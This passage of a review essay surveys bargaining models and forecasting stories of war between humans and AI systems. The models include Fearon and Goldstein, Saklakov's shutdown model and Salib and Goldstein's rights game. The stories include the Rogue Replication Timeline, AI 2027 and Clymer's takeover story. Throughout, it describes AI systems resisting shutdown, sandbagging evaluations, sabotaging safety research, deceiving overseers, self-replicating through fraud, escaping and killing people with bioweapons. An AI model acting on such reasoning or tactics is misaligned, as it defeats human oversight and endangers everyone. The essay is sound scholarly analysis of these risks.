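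### Goldstein's case for pessimism

Goldstein applies this model to AGI and argues that both mechanisms are unusually likely to operate. He measures the cost of war as the fraction of the prize that it destroys. If each side has an even chance and war destroys 20%, each expects 0.4 from fighting, and any AI share between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. (The formula printed in the paper puts the upper limit at 0.4 as well, which would leave no range at all, but this looks like a slip.)

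#### Disagreement about strength

AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from a score on a multiple-choice test. There has been no war between humans and AI to learn from. Much of the fighting might be over information and control of the internet, and weapons such as germs and nerve gas might not harm an AI system. Developers can't read a system's plans from its internal workings, and systems often behave unexpectedly in new situations.

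Goldstein recognises that two sides could be equally unsure who would win and still settle, so he adds reasons why their estimates would diverge. AI systems and humans might analyse the same evidence very differently. Some human leaders might refuse to believe that an AI system could be a real opponent, and would in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. Bluffing would also work better than usual, because neither side would have a good estimate to check it against.

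The overconfidence argument seems the strongest of these. The claim about different ways of reasoning is less certain for language models, because they learn from human writing and their developers can test copies of them thousands of times. The direction of the errors also matters, because the bargaining range widens if the AI side underestimates itself.

#### Fast shifts in power

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the AI side to gain power quickly. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's accuracy and the data and computing power that go into it, suggest steady improvement for as long as companies keep spending. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems that improve AI systems could produce exponential growth. He compares this rise in power with cases in which states attacked or considered attacking a rising rival, such as Israel's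 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He also cites later work by Fearon, who found that rational sides may still be able to bargain through a continuous shift in power, so sudden jumps would be the most dangerous.

Some disputes are even harder to settle because the settlement itself would shift power. Humans would lose some of their power by granting AI systems even a limited right to improve themselves, and AI systems that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation. Fearon's example of this problem is the Golan Heights, high ground that gave a military advantage to whoever held it, so neither side could safely concede it.

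However, p, the chance of winning a war, depends on the relative strength of the two sides. A sudden improvement on a coding test doesn't produce a sudden increase in p, which also depends on factories, robots and electricity. If the human coalition has trustworthy AI systems of its own, the same progress strengthens both sides. Goldstein's argument is therefore most convincing if humans can't use advanced AI against advanced AI, which is close to what Karnofsky assumes when he treats AI systems as one bloc.

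#### Missing limits on war

Goldstein's third cause concerns how a war would escalate. Enemies often limit their wars without any formal agreement, for instance by not using gas or by stopping at a river. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this through focal points, boundaries so obvious that each side expects the other to notice them. In a small game Goldstein uses to illustrate the choice, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war therefore makes sense for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

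Many familiar limits on war depend on symmetry. A state spares enemy cities partly so that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems might have no cities, no civilians and no equivalent of prisoners of war. Their data centres might stand inside human cities, so humans couldn't attack them without killing people. Distance also protects human enemies from each other to some extent, because armies weaken as they move away from home. Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for software.

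#### Remedies

To reduce disagreement about strength, Goldstein proposes better measurement, more research into how models work internally, war games that involve AI systems, and designs that make AI systems analyse evidence more as people do. To address power shifts, he proposes limits on the growth of capabilities and on AI systems improving other AI systems. To make up for missing focal points, he proposes creating symmetry artificially. Developers could separate civilian from military AI systems. Governments could publish "price lists", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, that name the computing cluster they would destroy in return for each human city destroyed. Humans could also give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war might be about a border.

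He also suggests making war less attractive or harder to organise. Trade would give both sides more to lose. AI systems that take part in democratic institutions might be less likely to fight democracies, which almost never fight one another. Varying the designs of AI systems, or giving each system an identity as part of a particular country, could make it harder for them to unite.

Several of these ideas conflict. AI systems that can't coordinate are less dangerous as an army, but nobody could sign a treaty on their behalf or make them keep it. An AI state in Antarctica would have a border, but humans could no longer easily inspect what happened inside it. Better measurement removes mistakes about present strength but could also show humans more clearly that they are about to lose their advantage. Limits on growth address the commitment problem most directly, but humans would have to impose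 them before the AI side was strong enough to refuse.

### The threat of shutdown

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) starts from a single AI system that its overseers may switch off. The system earns a reward r in each period. If it cooperates, it faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown in each period. If it confronts humans instead, it loses C once and permanently removes the threat of shutdown.

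In his example, the system counts each period for 0.99 of the one before and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period. Cooperation is then worth about 50r and confrontation 99r − C, where r is the reward per period and C is what the system loses by confrontation. The system does better by confrontation if C is less than about 49r. A less patient system, which counts each period for only 0.9 of the one before, does better by cooperating even if C is zero.

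Saklakov then considers the human response. If the system loses nothing by confronting humans, a rational overseer who knows this will shut it down first, and no stable peace exists. Peace can last if confrontation would leave the system worse off, for example because harming humans goes against its own goals.

The result depends heavily on Saklakov's simplifying assumption that confrontation always succeeds. If it instead succeeded half the time and otherwise ended in shutdown, confrontation in the example above would be worth less than 50r even at no cost, and the system would cooperate. The model also fixes the chance of shutdown, which leaves out a possible spiral. If frightened overseers raised that chance from 1% to 5%, cooperation would be worth only about 17r, and the system would accept a much higher cost of confrontation.

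### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein recast the shutdown problem as an argument about law. An AI system is currently its developer's property. If its goals overlap by 40% with the developer's, the developer would rather replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%, and the state would protect the developer's right to do so. A capable system that expects this has a strong reason to resist. The argument covers only moderately powerful systems, the same middle range that Goldstein considers in his own paper.

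Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutdown, retraining and total control. Each side tries to disempower the other permanently, because a partial attack would invite a counterattack. In the payoffs below, the AI systems' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

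If humans attack, AI systems get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore AI systems, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing only its own move. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because both sides would be better off if they ignored each other.

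Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. The order reflects the assumptions that attackers have the advantage and that the winner seizes much of what the loser had. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could fit the situation. If each side could do so much damage before losing that a one-sided attack was worth less than 3,000 to the attacker, mutual restraint would also be an equilibrium.

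#### Why a right not to be deleted isn't enough

Threats of punishment wouldn't deter an AI system that already expects deletion, so Salib and Goldstein look for a legal change that would make peace more attractive. They first consider giving AI systems a right not to be switched off or reprogrammed, while still allowing humans to make them work for human goals. They suppose that when humans exploit AI systems and the AI systems obey, this right changes the payoffs to 1,500 for AI systems and 3,500 for humans. AI systems would get only 1,000 from fighting, so they now obey.

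This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to share with the AI systems they exploit. They would have to leave the AI systems more than 1,000 to prevent a revolt, and keep more than 3,000 themselves to prefer exploitation to leaving the systems alone. Those shares add up to more than 4,000, so humans could not meet both conditions. Humans also only lose from the right, so AI systems have reason to doubt that humans will keep respecting it.

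#### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. Courts can enforce small deals between humans and AI systems, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to fight, because no court would be left after a successful attack. In a small deal, an AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Property rights would stop the AI system's owner from confiscating the payment, and the right to sue would stop people from using threats of destruction to dictate the terms.

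In one model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. An attack ends all trade, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally only increase the number of deals needed. That is true only for patient players. If each deal counts for a fraction g of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − g), which exceeds 5,000 only if g is above 0.9994. Even without discounting, the expected value falls below 5,000 if the chance that trade will end is more than about 1 in 1,667 per deal. Players who make one deal a day could discount the future by about 20% a year and still meet the threshold for g, but almost nobody would be patient enough to meet it with one deal a year.

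War is still possible in the model even with trade. Salib and Goldstein call the new game a "stag hunt", in which mutual attack and mutual cooperation are both equilibria, so a side that expects an attack should still attack. Peace requires less trust as trade becomes more valuable. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should cooperate only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will. At 6,000, it needs to be more than 50% sure, and at 14,000 only 10%. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become very large, and they argue that legal rights would also signal that humans intend to cooperate.

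They support the link between trade and peace with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence makes the mechanism believable, but neither case involved a group that expected to be able to do without the other soon.

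### Objections and replies

#### Will humans have anything to sell?

Salib and Goldstein answer this with comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain from trade even if it is worse at everything. They imagine an AI system that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but controlling repair robots would use computing time that it could spend finding primes. It might therefore pay humans to do the repairs, and the better it became at finding primes, the more that time would be worth. They admit that this argument fails if the system is short of something that humans also need, such as energy. It would then do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

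Aydin Mohseni argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that greater AI capability doesn't increase the share of resources an AI side would give humans. In his model, an AI side that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only in return for what they add. If it could produce 80% of its output without them, it would give up at most 20% of the resources. Greater capability raises what it can produce alone and what it can produce with humans in the same proportion, so the share depends only on how much it needs humans.

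To illustrate in his terms, suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth as many to live as well as before. Trade can then keep people living that well only while the AI side would lose more than a tenth of its output without their help. Comparative advantage shows that human help would be worth something, but not that it would be worth that much.

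This is a strong objection to relying on trade permanently, but it isn't a prediction of war. Mohseni compares the peaceful bargain with life before AI, and a bargain that leaves humans worse off than they were then can still be peaceful. He accepts that humans would be no worse off if the AI side could get all it wanted without taking anything from them. He doubts this would happen if the AI side's goals had no natural limit, because it would then compete with people for land, energy and materials.

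#### Would rights make AI systems more dangerous?

Property rights could let AI systems buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They concede that delay could be harmful if the system used the time to become too powerful for humans to resist. To reduce this risk, they would make the rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to become better able to harm humans. They also oppose giving AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight, or keep their activities private.

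The reply depends on the claim that war is almost certain without rights, which comes from the prisoner's dilemma. If the situation without rights already has a peaceful equilibrium, as in the alternative games they mention, rights could create a new danger.

#### Does law matter in a conflict like this?

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law, and not only the balance of power, can affect what happens, because judges, police officers and company managers mostly follow it and wouldn't all start to honour contracts with AI systems on their own at the right moment. This seems right while human institutions still work. Mohseni's objection concerns a later period, when humans have no leverage. Someone would still have to enforce the law, and if the enforcer were another AI system, the outcome would depend on whether that system cared about people.

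### What a lasting deal would need

Solving the commitment problem requires a way to make promises binding. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation between people and machines, distinguishes "soft" commitment devices from "hard" ones. Soft devices, such as penalties, change what a party wants to do, while hard devices remove an option, like burning one's boats. A party can sometimes bind itself alone, but in other cases several parties must agree, and a promise may depend on what others do. The contracts Salib and Goldstein propose are soft devices and need a court to enforce them. Hardware that physically couldn't run a more powerful model would be a hard device.

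In Mohseni's model, humans can stop AI development or let it continue. They sometimes stop it even though both sides would gain from continuing, because they expect worse terms later. A binding commitment on how to divide the gains later would prevent this loss, but it would have to hold against a party that might by then outthink whoever enforces it. Its terms would also reflect bargaining power at the time of signing, so Mohseni recommends establishing such commitments while humans can still stop development.

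He also warns that a rule of stopping any system that looks highly capable gives capable systems a reason to do badly on tests, even if they are well disposed towards people. The tests then stop revealing capability just when humans need to know it. This sandbagging would worsen both of Fearon's problems, because humans would misjudge the AI side's present strength and how fast it was growing.

Humans could also rely on threats. Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AI systems if they took over. In Fearon's terms, this raises the cost a. To illustrate, if p = 0.6, raising a from 0.1 to 0.4 would lower the smallest share that the AI side accepts from 0.5 to 0.2. A similar condition holds in Mohseni's model when the AI side no longer needs people at all. If humans need a tenth of the resources, they must be able to destroy more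 than a tenth of the AI side's possible output. As that output grows, the same threat would destroy a smaller share of it. A dead hand system could also go off by accident, or the AI side could disable it before attacking.

### Adding a third party

All these models have one human player, or begin with one. This is a large simplification even if no humans join the AI side. Salib and Goldstein note that a company benefits from shutting down a misaligned system, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. A company that would suffer only a small part of the harm from a war could provoke one that humanity as a whole would rather avoid.

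Human supporters of an AI side would also change the bargaining. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI side has a 0.6 chance of winning with their support and 0.4 without it. The human coalition would then give up as much as 0.2 of the prize to get them to leave, and the AI side would give up as much to keep them. A deal between the two main parties might not last while these supporters can change the balance by accepting a better offer. The probability of winning, p, therefore can't be a fixed number in a conflict with a mixed community.

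Human supporters would also weaken some of Goldstein's pessimism about limits on war. A mixed community has civilians, homes and perhaps territory, so each side would have things to lose that the other could spare. The community may already be able to make contracts and hold property, since its human members can sign for the AI systems. But those members could also reconnect power or hide equipment, helping the AI side survive attacks that would otherwise have destroyed it.

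Little formal work exists on war and peace between humans and AI. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that takes up Salib and Goldstein's game, found almost no formal models of strategic interaction between humans and AGI, let alone models with several human groups. Saklakov discusses whether two misaligned AGIs would combine against humans or compete with each other, but leaves the formal analysis to future work.

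Mohseni's paper comes closest, because one part of it divides humans into groups. If several identical groups can supply what the AI side needs, they undercut one another, and each ends up with only what it would get if bargaining failed, however much the AI side depends on the input. An AI side might therefore get human help for little in return, as long as it could find other helpers. A group that alone controls something essential, such as chip production, is in a much better position. In a computed example, such a group stays better off than before AI until the AI side is nearly independent, while everybody else becomes worse off much earlier unless the AI side cares about them. The two groups of humans would then want different things from a conflict. But Mohseni doesn't model a fight between them or let any group join the AI side in a war.

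### Outbreak or duration?

The models explain why a war might start, but very little about how long it would last. In the basic bargaining model, war is a single random draw, and the winner takes everything. In Salib and Goldstein's game, play ends after an attack, and in Saklakov's model, a confrontation succeeds at once. The models' account of how war starts is also incomplete. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon about war between states, argues that his conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, and that any particular war starts partly by chance.

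If fighting takes time, the two mechanisms suggest wars of different lengths. A war that starts from disagreement about strength should often be short, because battles show each side what the other can do. In the earlier illustration, the AI side demanded at least 0.7 because it put its chance of winning at 0.8. If early defeats lowered that estimate to 0.7, it would accept as little as 0.6. Humans were willing to offer 0.65, so the two could settle. The war would last longer if the AI side could keep changing its methods, because the results of earlier battles would then be of little use for predicting later ones.

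A commitment problem doesn't go away this way. If humans attack to prevent the AI side from growing, they have a reason to keep fighting until they are sure it can't recover. They may never be sure, because a few hidden copies could start again. The AI side can't trust a ceasefire that lets humans keep searching for those copies. Of all the causes of war in these models, commitment problems give the best reason to expect a long war, provided that neither side can destroy the other.

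A lack of focal points for limiting war, by contrast, probably makes a war shorter. A total war uses up people, machines and power supplies quickly, while enemies who respect some limits can keep fighting for years. Goldstein's proposed remedies for escalation could therefore make a war less destructive per year but longer.

Goldstein describes one form of conflict that could plausibly last. Loosely coordinated AI systems inside existing states, without a government of their own, might fight a civil war or guerrilla campaign that disrupts human institutions. Weak states would be the most vulnerable, and an AI victory in one could produce an AI state that later fights wars with other states. He raises this scenario to answer doubts that AI systems could organise well enough for war, but he doesn't model how such a campaign would continue or end.

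## Written narratives of conflict with AI groups

Written narratives are more detailed than the formal models because a story has to include dates, numbers and people's actions. Four narratives from 2025 describe AI systems that escape human control or work against it from inside a company, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a fifth in 2026. The Rogue Replication Timeline comes closest of the five to describing a long conflict. Its AI groups spend more than a year in public view before any of them is strong enough to threaten human control.

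### How a rogue population would pay for itself

Rogue replication is the spread of AI systems that run copies of themselves and pay for the computing power without human permission. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), written for METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes examined what could stop it. In their scenario, people lose control of a capable model because its developer releases it openly, someone steals it or it escapes. Copies of the model then earn money and spend it on computing power for more copies. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to the copies growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The copies could make money through fraud instead of competing with honest businesses, and the authorities would have trouble finding all their servers.

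How fast the population grows depends on how much money each copy has left after its expenses and how much a new copy costs. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day and spends $50 of it on computing power, and that setting up a new copy costs $500. Each copy can then pay for a fiftieth of a new one every day, so the population grows by 2% a day and doubles in about five weeks. If the authorities shut down 1% of the copies each day, doubling takes about ten weeks, and if they shut down 3%, the population shrinks.

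A copy's income would also fall as the population grew, because the copies would compete for the same customers and victims. In the example with a daily loss of 1%, growth stops once each copy earns only $55. The supply of hardware also limits the population, as do identity checks by the firms that rent it out. A population at its limit could lose and replace copies for years without getting closer to victory, which is a fairly plausible way for a conflict to become chronic. But if computing power in the example cost just a fifth more, a copy would spend everything it earned and the population could no longer replace its losses.

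People appear in this model mainly as customers, victims and suppliers. They don't have to share the agents' aims or even know they are dealing with an AI system.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), by Alvin Ånestrand, who blogs about AI forecasting, follows a population of self-replicating AIs from its beginnings to a peace settlement. It borrows its setting from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of ever stronger models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. The stories diverge in mid-2026. In Ånestrand's version, the first model able to spread without human help exists in early 2026, and about six months later a developer releases a model with this ability for anyone to run. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with instructions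 and some cryptocurrency to start with.

By November 2026 about 100,000 rogue AIs are active around the world. Ånestrand sorts them by what they are trying to do:

- 70% earn money, legally or illegally. Most send part of it to the people or companies that released them, and the others earn only to make more copies.
- 20% wage cyberwarfare. States release them because their origin is hard to trace and because they take risks that human operators would avoid.
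- 7% have other goals, such as helping as many people as possible or spreading a particular message. Some have instructions to do whatever they want.
- 3% try to cause destruction. Some are following a malicious or merely curious person's instructions, and others have damaged their own safeguards while trying to get round them.

#### Who is fighting whom

The rogue AIs are not a single side. Ånestrand counts an AI as rogue if it is beyond anyone's control, even if it still follows its first instructions and sends money home. Only about 3,000 of the 100,000 want to destroy something, and governments hunt these first. Many of the others belong to some kind of mixed community, because an owner, a state or an online group has uses for them. Some meet in online groups with human members and work on improving themselves, though they can't do much beyond adjusting existing models. Others try to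 free AI systems that companies still control.

The driver is largely economic, since people have a reason to release copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs. The open release in mid-2026 that starts the first wave matters much less, because Ånestrand lists other ways the wave could start, and in the story thefts and leaks renew the population within months.

#### Numbers and limits

The rogue AI population reaches about 1 million in April 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year. It doubles every six or seven weeks between November and April, and then growth slows sharply. During this period, stronger copies of Agent-2 replace most of the early rogue AIs. Agent-2 gets out after China steals it and both superpowers let it carry out cyberattacks on its own. Some copies rent servers, and a hosting firm or one of its employees notices and sells access to the model, because reporting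 it would probably lead to confiscation without compensation.

A reader asked why the effects weren't larger, and Ånestrand answered that Agent-2 is too big for the population to exceed a few million instances. In *AI 2027* the model is about 3 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, since one set of servers can run many instances of a loaded model at once. The cap depends at least as much on the amount of specialised hardware the rogue AIs can rent, steal or borrow as on the model's size.

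Ånestrand also expects rogue AIs to stay a few months behind the best models, because openly available models lag behind those that companies keep to themselves. Because of this lag, the human coalition always has stronger systems than its opponents during the middle period of his story. The rogue AIs can't win, but they are too numerous and too useful for anyone to remove them all.

#### How states and firms respond

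Governments set up teams to track rogue AIs and build systems to monitor the use of computing power. OpenBrain and other leading firms help, with American AI systems supporting US allies and Chinese ones supporting China's partners. Shutting down most of the world's data centres would be the surest remedy, but no government is willing to accept the consequences.

By spring 2027 many countries have made it a crime to pay or assist a rogue AI, and they require hosting firms to check their customers' identities thoroughly. Firms that earn a lot from rogue AIs oppose the checks, and some countries welcome rogue AIs as additional workers instead of restricting them. The rogue AIs evade many of the new rules by hacking or by finding people to help them. The coalition's members disagree about whether rogue AIs are a threat or a workforce, and the strongest members keep releasing rogue AIs of their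 own against each other.

#### Who works with the rogue AIs

The rogue AIs need people to pass identity checks, provide servers and do physical tasks. They recruit these people by paying, persuading, deceiving or coercing them. Their helpers include intelligence services, hosting firms, buyers on an online labour market called the Black Box, and owners who live on the AIs' earnings. A terrorist organisation uses a small group of Agent-2 copies to develop a biological weapon and hold millions of people to ransom. Developing the weapon takes months because the organisation's laboratory equipment is poor.

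The largest group of helpers acts in public. Several hundred thousand rogue AIs and a few million people support a campaign for AI rights, and 20% of people polled favour legal rights for AI systems. Meanwhile, fraud and cyberattacks cause anti-AI protests, some with more than 50,000 participants. Attempts to unite the two movements mostly fail. This division would probably prolong the conflict, because a government trying to remove every rogue AI would have to prosecute many of its own citizens.

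One reader of the Rogue Replication Timeline thought Ånestrand still underestimated the role of humans. The reader expected that AI systems would spread, change and remain roughly human-level for a while, and that they would put much of their early effort into building power bases of loyal people, including cults. Ånestrand agreed that some might, and compared the AI rights movement to such a power base. If the reader is right, a smaller share of rogue AIs would simply earn money, and the conflict would be more political.

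#### How it ends

In August 2027 an engineered pandemic breaks out, perhaps from the terrorists' weapon or from careless research. People who can no longer work in person find that AI systems do remote work more cheaply, and hostility to AI grows stronger than ever. In October, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain is about to replace it with a safer model. It escapes, copies itself widely and starts work on its successor, Agent-5.

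The escape makes the United States and China cooperate. They build an aligned superintelligence called Consensus-1 and introduce secure hardware that rogue AIs can't use. Agent-5 faces an opponent with more resources, but each side could destroy the other, so they negotiate. Agent-5 gets territory in space. Two politically balanced "half-worlds" remain on Earth and expand into the solar system under a treaty that superintelligent systems oversee.

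The weak rogue AIs keep the conflict going for over a year, while a strong one ends it within months. This makes sense because nobody can negotiate peace with a million agents that have different goals and no common leadership, whereas Agent-5 can make an offer on its own behalf and is powerful enough to be taken seriously. Whether the settlement would hold depends almost entirely on Consensus-1, which both sides must trust to enforce the treaty. The conflict would last much longer if the superpowers couldn't build Consensus-1 in time or didn't trust each other to help design it.

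Ånestrand had considered a different course while planning the story, in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* (2025). He expected Agent-4 to lie low after its escape to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips, while OpenBrain sent modified copies of it to hunt the others. That conflict could easily last longer, since neither a hidden Agent-4 nor the hunters would have an occasion to negotiate.

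### AI 2027 and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, the AI side is a workforce inside OpenBrain rather than a rogue population, and most of the people around it believe they manage it. By September 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Their training has rewarded success at difficult tasks, but honesty only where somebody could check it. Agent-4 develops its own aims, roughly to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid losing power. Individual copies don't care whether they survive, because OpenBrain stops and starts them all the time, but the collective tries to survive, much as a company does while its staff come and go.

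Agent-4 therefore has a motive for conflict but little to gain from starting one. OpenBrain lets it run the company's computer security and design Agent-5, and it would lose both roles if it openly escaped. Instead, it quietly sabotages the safety research that might expose it and plans to make Agent-5 share its aims. Researchers notice that some copies of Agent-4 do better at safety work when random noise disturbs their calculations, which suggests that the copies were using some of their ability to do the work badly. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo by the researchers to the *New York Times*. A committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

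In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, with more monitoring and training. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust through good advice and skilful persuasion. Americans let AI systems direct a fast expansion of factories and robots because they fear China, and the same expansion happens in China. The American and Chinese systems then agree on a joint successor, which both governments believe is a peacekeeper. The successor needs people until robots can do their work, and in 2030 it kills almost everybody with biological weapons.

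No human coalition fights back in this ending, because people voluntarily give the AI side factories, robots and military systems. The conflict stays short because the story assumes the AI side can keep deceiving everyone important for more than two years. The story makes the deception easier by giving most of the evidence to people who would lose a race if they acted on it.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and finds proof that the system has been deceiving its managers. OpenBrain shuts it down and develops more transparent models, which eventually reach superintelligence. China's leading AI system, also misaligned, makes a secret deal with the American one against the Chinese government's interests. Humans survive, but a small American group controls the world's most powerful technology. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026), introducing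 later work by the same team, describe the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

The race ending is better evidence of what Lifland and colleagues expected than the slowdown ending. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step, and then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted a more hopeful one. They recall in their notes to the scenario that the hopeful version was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They recommend neither ending. The slowdown ending shows which steps they thought might save humanity, and it depends on an AI system that accepts its own shutdown without resisting.

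### A rogue AI with a dozen host states

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story about what Agent-4 would do if it resisted, Kokotajlo later admitted that this was a flaw. *AI 2027* put the other companies 3–9 months behind OpenBrain, but at the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for first place. In the new story, two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. One of them, Elaris Labs, has a largely trustworthy model called Elara-3.

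In September 2027 Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real aims. It doesn't want to escape alone, because it would have few servers and no powerful allies. It lets Chinese hackers steal it and secretly partners with China's leading model, which is also misaligned and later takes the name Deep-2. The US government orders Agent-4's shutdown in late October, and China also stops running it. By then Agent-4 has sent copies of itself to several smaller computing centres around the world.

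In early November, Agent-4 makes itself available to anyone with enough hardware and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that Washington shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It offers them technology that would keep them from falling hopelessly behind, points out that they could shut it down at any time, and hints to some leaders that it could help them personally. Over a dozen states accept, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan.

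Agent-4 and its hosts form the most detailed mixed community in any of the narratives. Agent-4 needs the hosts' data centres, weapons and political influence. Their governments have a reasonable motive for working with it, because they fear that an American superintelligence would leave them with no say in the world. Agent-4 also creates some of the need for its services by secretly strengthening criminal groups. Governments that use it for policing then see a sharp fall in crime.

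The American coalition competes for the same supporters. The United States threatens host states with trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats. It also offers 15% of the country's AI computing power to governments that allow inspections of their large data centres, and gives its closest allies votes on some major decisions about AI. Many countries accept. Others refuse because the United States could later withdraw its help, whereas a copy of Agent-4 on their own servers would remain theirs.

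Open violence begins on 4 December 2027, when Iranian drones attack an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but does not escalate further. Agent-4 and Deep-2, which had hoped for a wider war among humans, put their chance of taking over at only 10% and expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. They propose to Elara-3 that they divide the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 and the people it serves get the remaining quarter and the Earth.

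The terms look odd for two parties that would probably lose a war. In Fearon's bargaining model, a side facing an opponent with a 10% chance of winning would give up 75% of the prize only if it expected the war to do it damage worth at least 65% of the prize. The deal is believable in the story because the two sides have different attitudes to risk. Elara-3 shares its users' horror of mass death and would rather secure a small share than risk everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 will accept a high risk of destruction if the possible gain is large enough.

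A commitment problem should still make war likely, because Elara-3 would soon be strong enough to break its promise. The AI systems deal with this by designing a stronger system, again named Consensus-1, to enforce the bargain. Until it is ready, inspectors shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and governments search for hidden data centres and laboratories. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes almost a year, so the quick hardware change in Ånestrand's scenario looks optimistic. The White House knows about the division of space, but the host governments don't, and their AI partners later abandon them.

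The conflict lasts about two months, from Agent-4's public release to the treaty. Kokotajlo thought the sequence somewhat too fast and too hopeful, and said the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. The story's author also thought the treaty could plausibly fail in 2028 and lead to a world war. He chose the branch where the treaty holds, largely because it was easier to model. The same reason may apply to other stories, since a long war with many states and several AI systems has so many possible turns that writers have a practical incentive to end it early.

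In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's other large scenario of 2026, the United States and China avoid such a war by agreeing to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except the files that contain their models, so that outsiders can check what they are doing. The plan is meant to first settle the dispute among humans, which gives a rogue AI a dozen allies in the story about Agent-4.

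### Clymer's two-year takeover

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), by Redwood Research safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes a much stronger opponent than the one in METR's analysis of the economics of rogue replication, which Clymer had co-written a few months earlier. The story begins in the first half of 2025, when a company called OpenEye trains a model named U3. U3 soon does most of the company's research and keeps improving itself. Some employees worry that they can't follow its reasoning, but commercial and international competition keeps the project going.

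In the plot Ånestrand summarises in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, U3 becomes superintelligent, hides its real aims and takes control of OpenEye's computers. It also gives itself to foreign spies and slips onto the internet from a poorly protected server, and nobody notices. The escaped copies work with those still inside OpenEye, so the AI side can use the company's hardware and also move freely outside it.

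U3 needs people for experiments, political conflict and physical work, and it gets most of their help by deception. Scientists test parts of a biological weapon for U3 while believing they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. U3 also stirs up a war between the United States and China, hoping they will use their nuclear weapons on a large scale, but this largely fails. It finds criminal groups and cults it can manipulate, and vaccinates them in advance.

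In June 2026, U3 releases engineered pathogens in 30 large cities. Its vaccinated helpers set up industrial bases, which let it rebuild faster than the other survivors. As society collapses, U3 offers vaccines and outbreak-resistant food crops to people who surrender. Some refuse and keep fighting, but U3 has outlasted them by the end of the year.

Clymer's story contains a war of about six months, with humans on both sides. The war is short because most of the human coalition is dead or starving before it knows who the enemy is. U3 also has almost every advantage, including secret access to a leading company's computers, pathogens it can design mostly in simulation, and advanced robots for use after the collapse. Without the robots and the industrial bases, U3 would depend on the survivors and would have to bargain with them or control them by force.

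### A superintelligence that stays hidden

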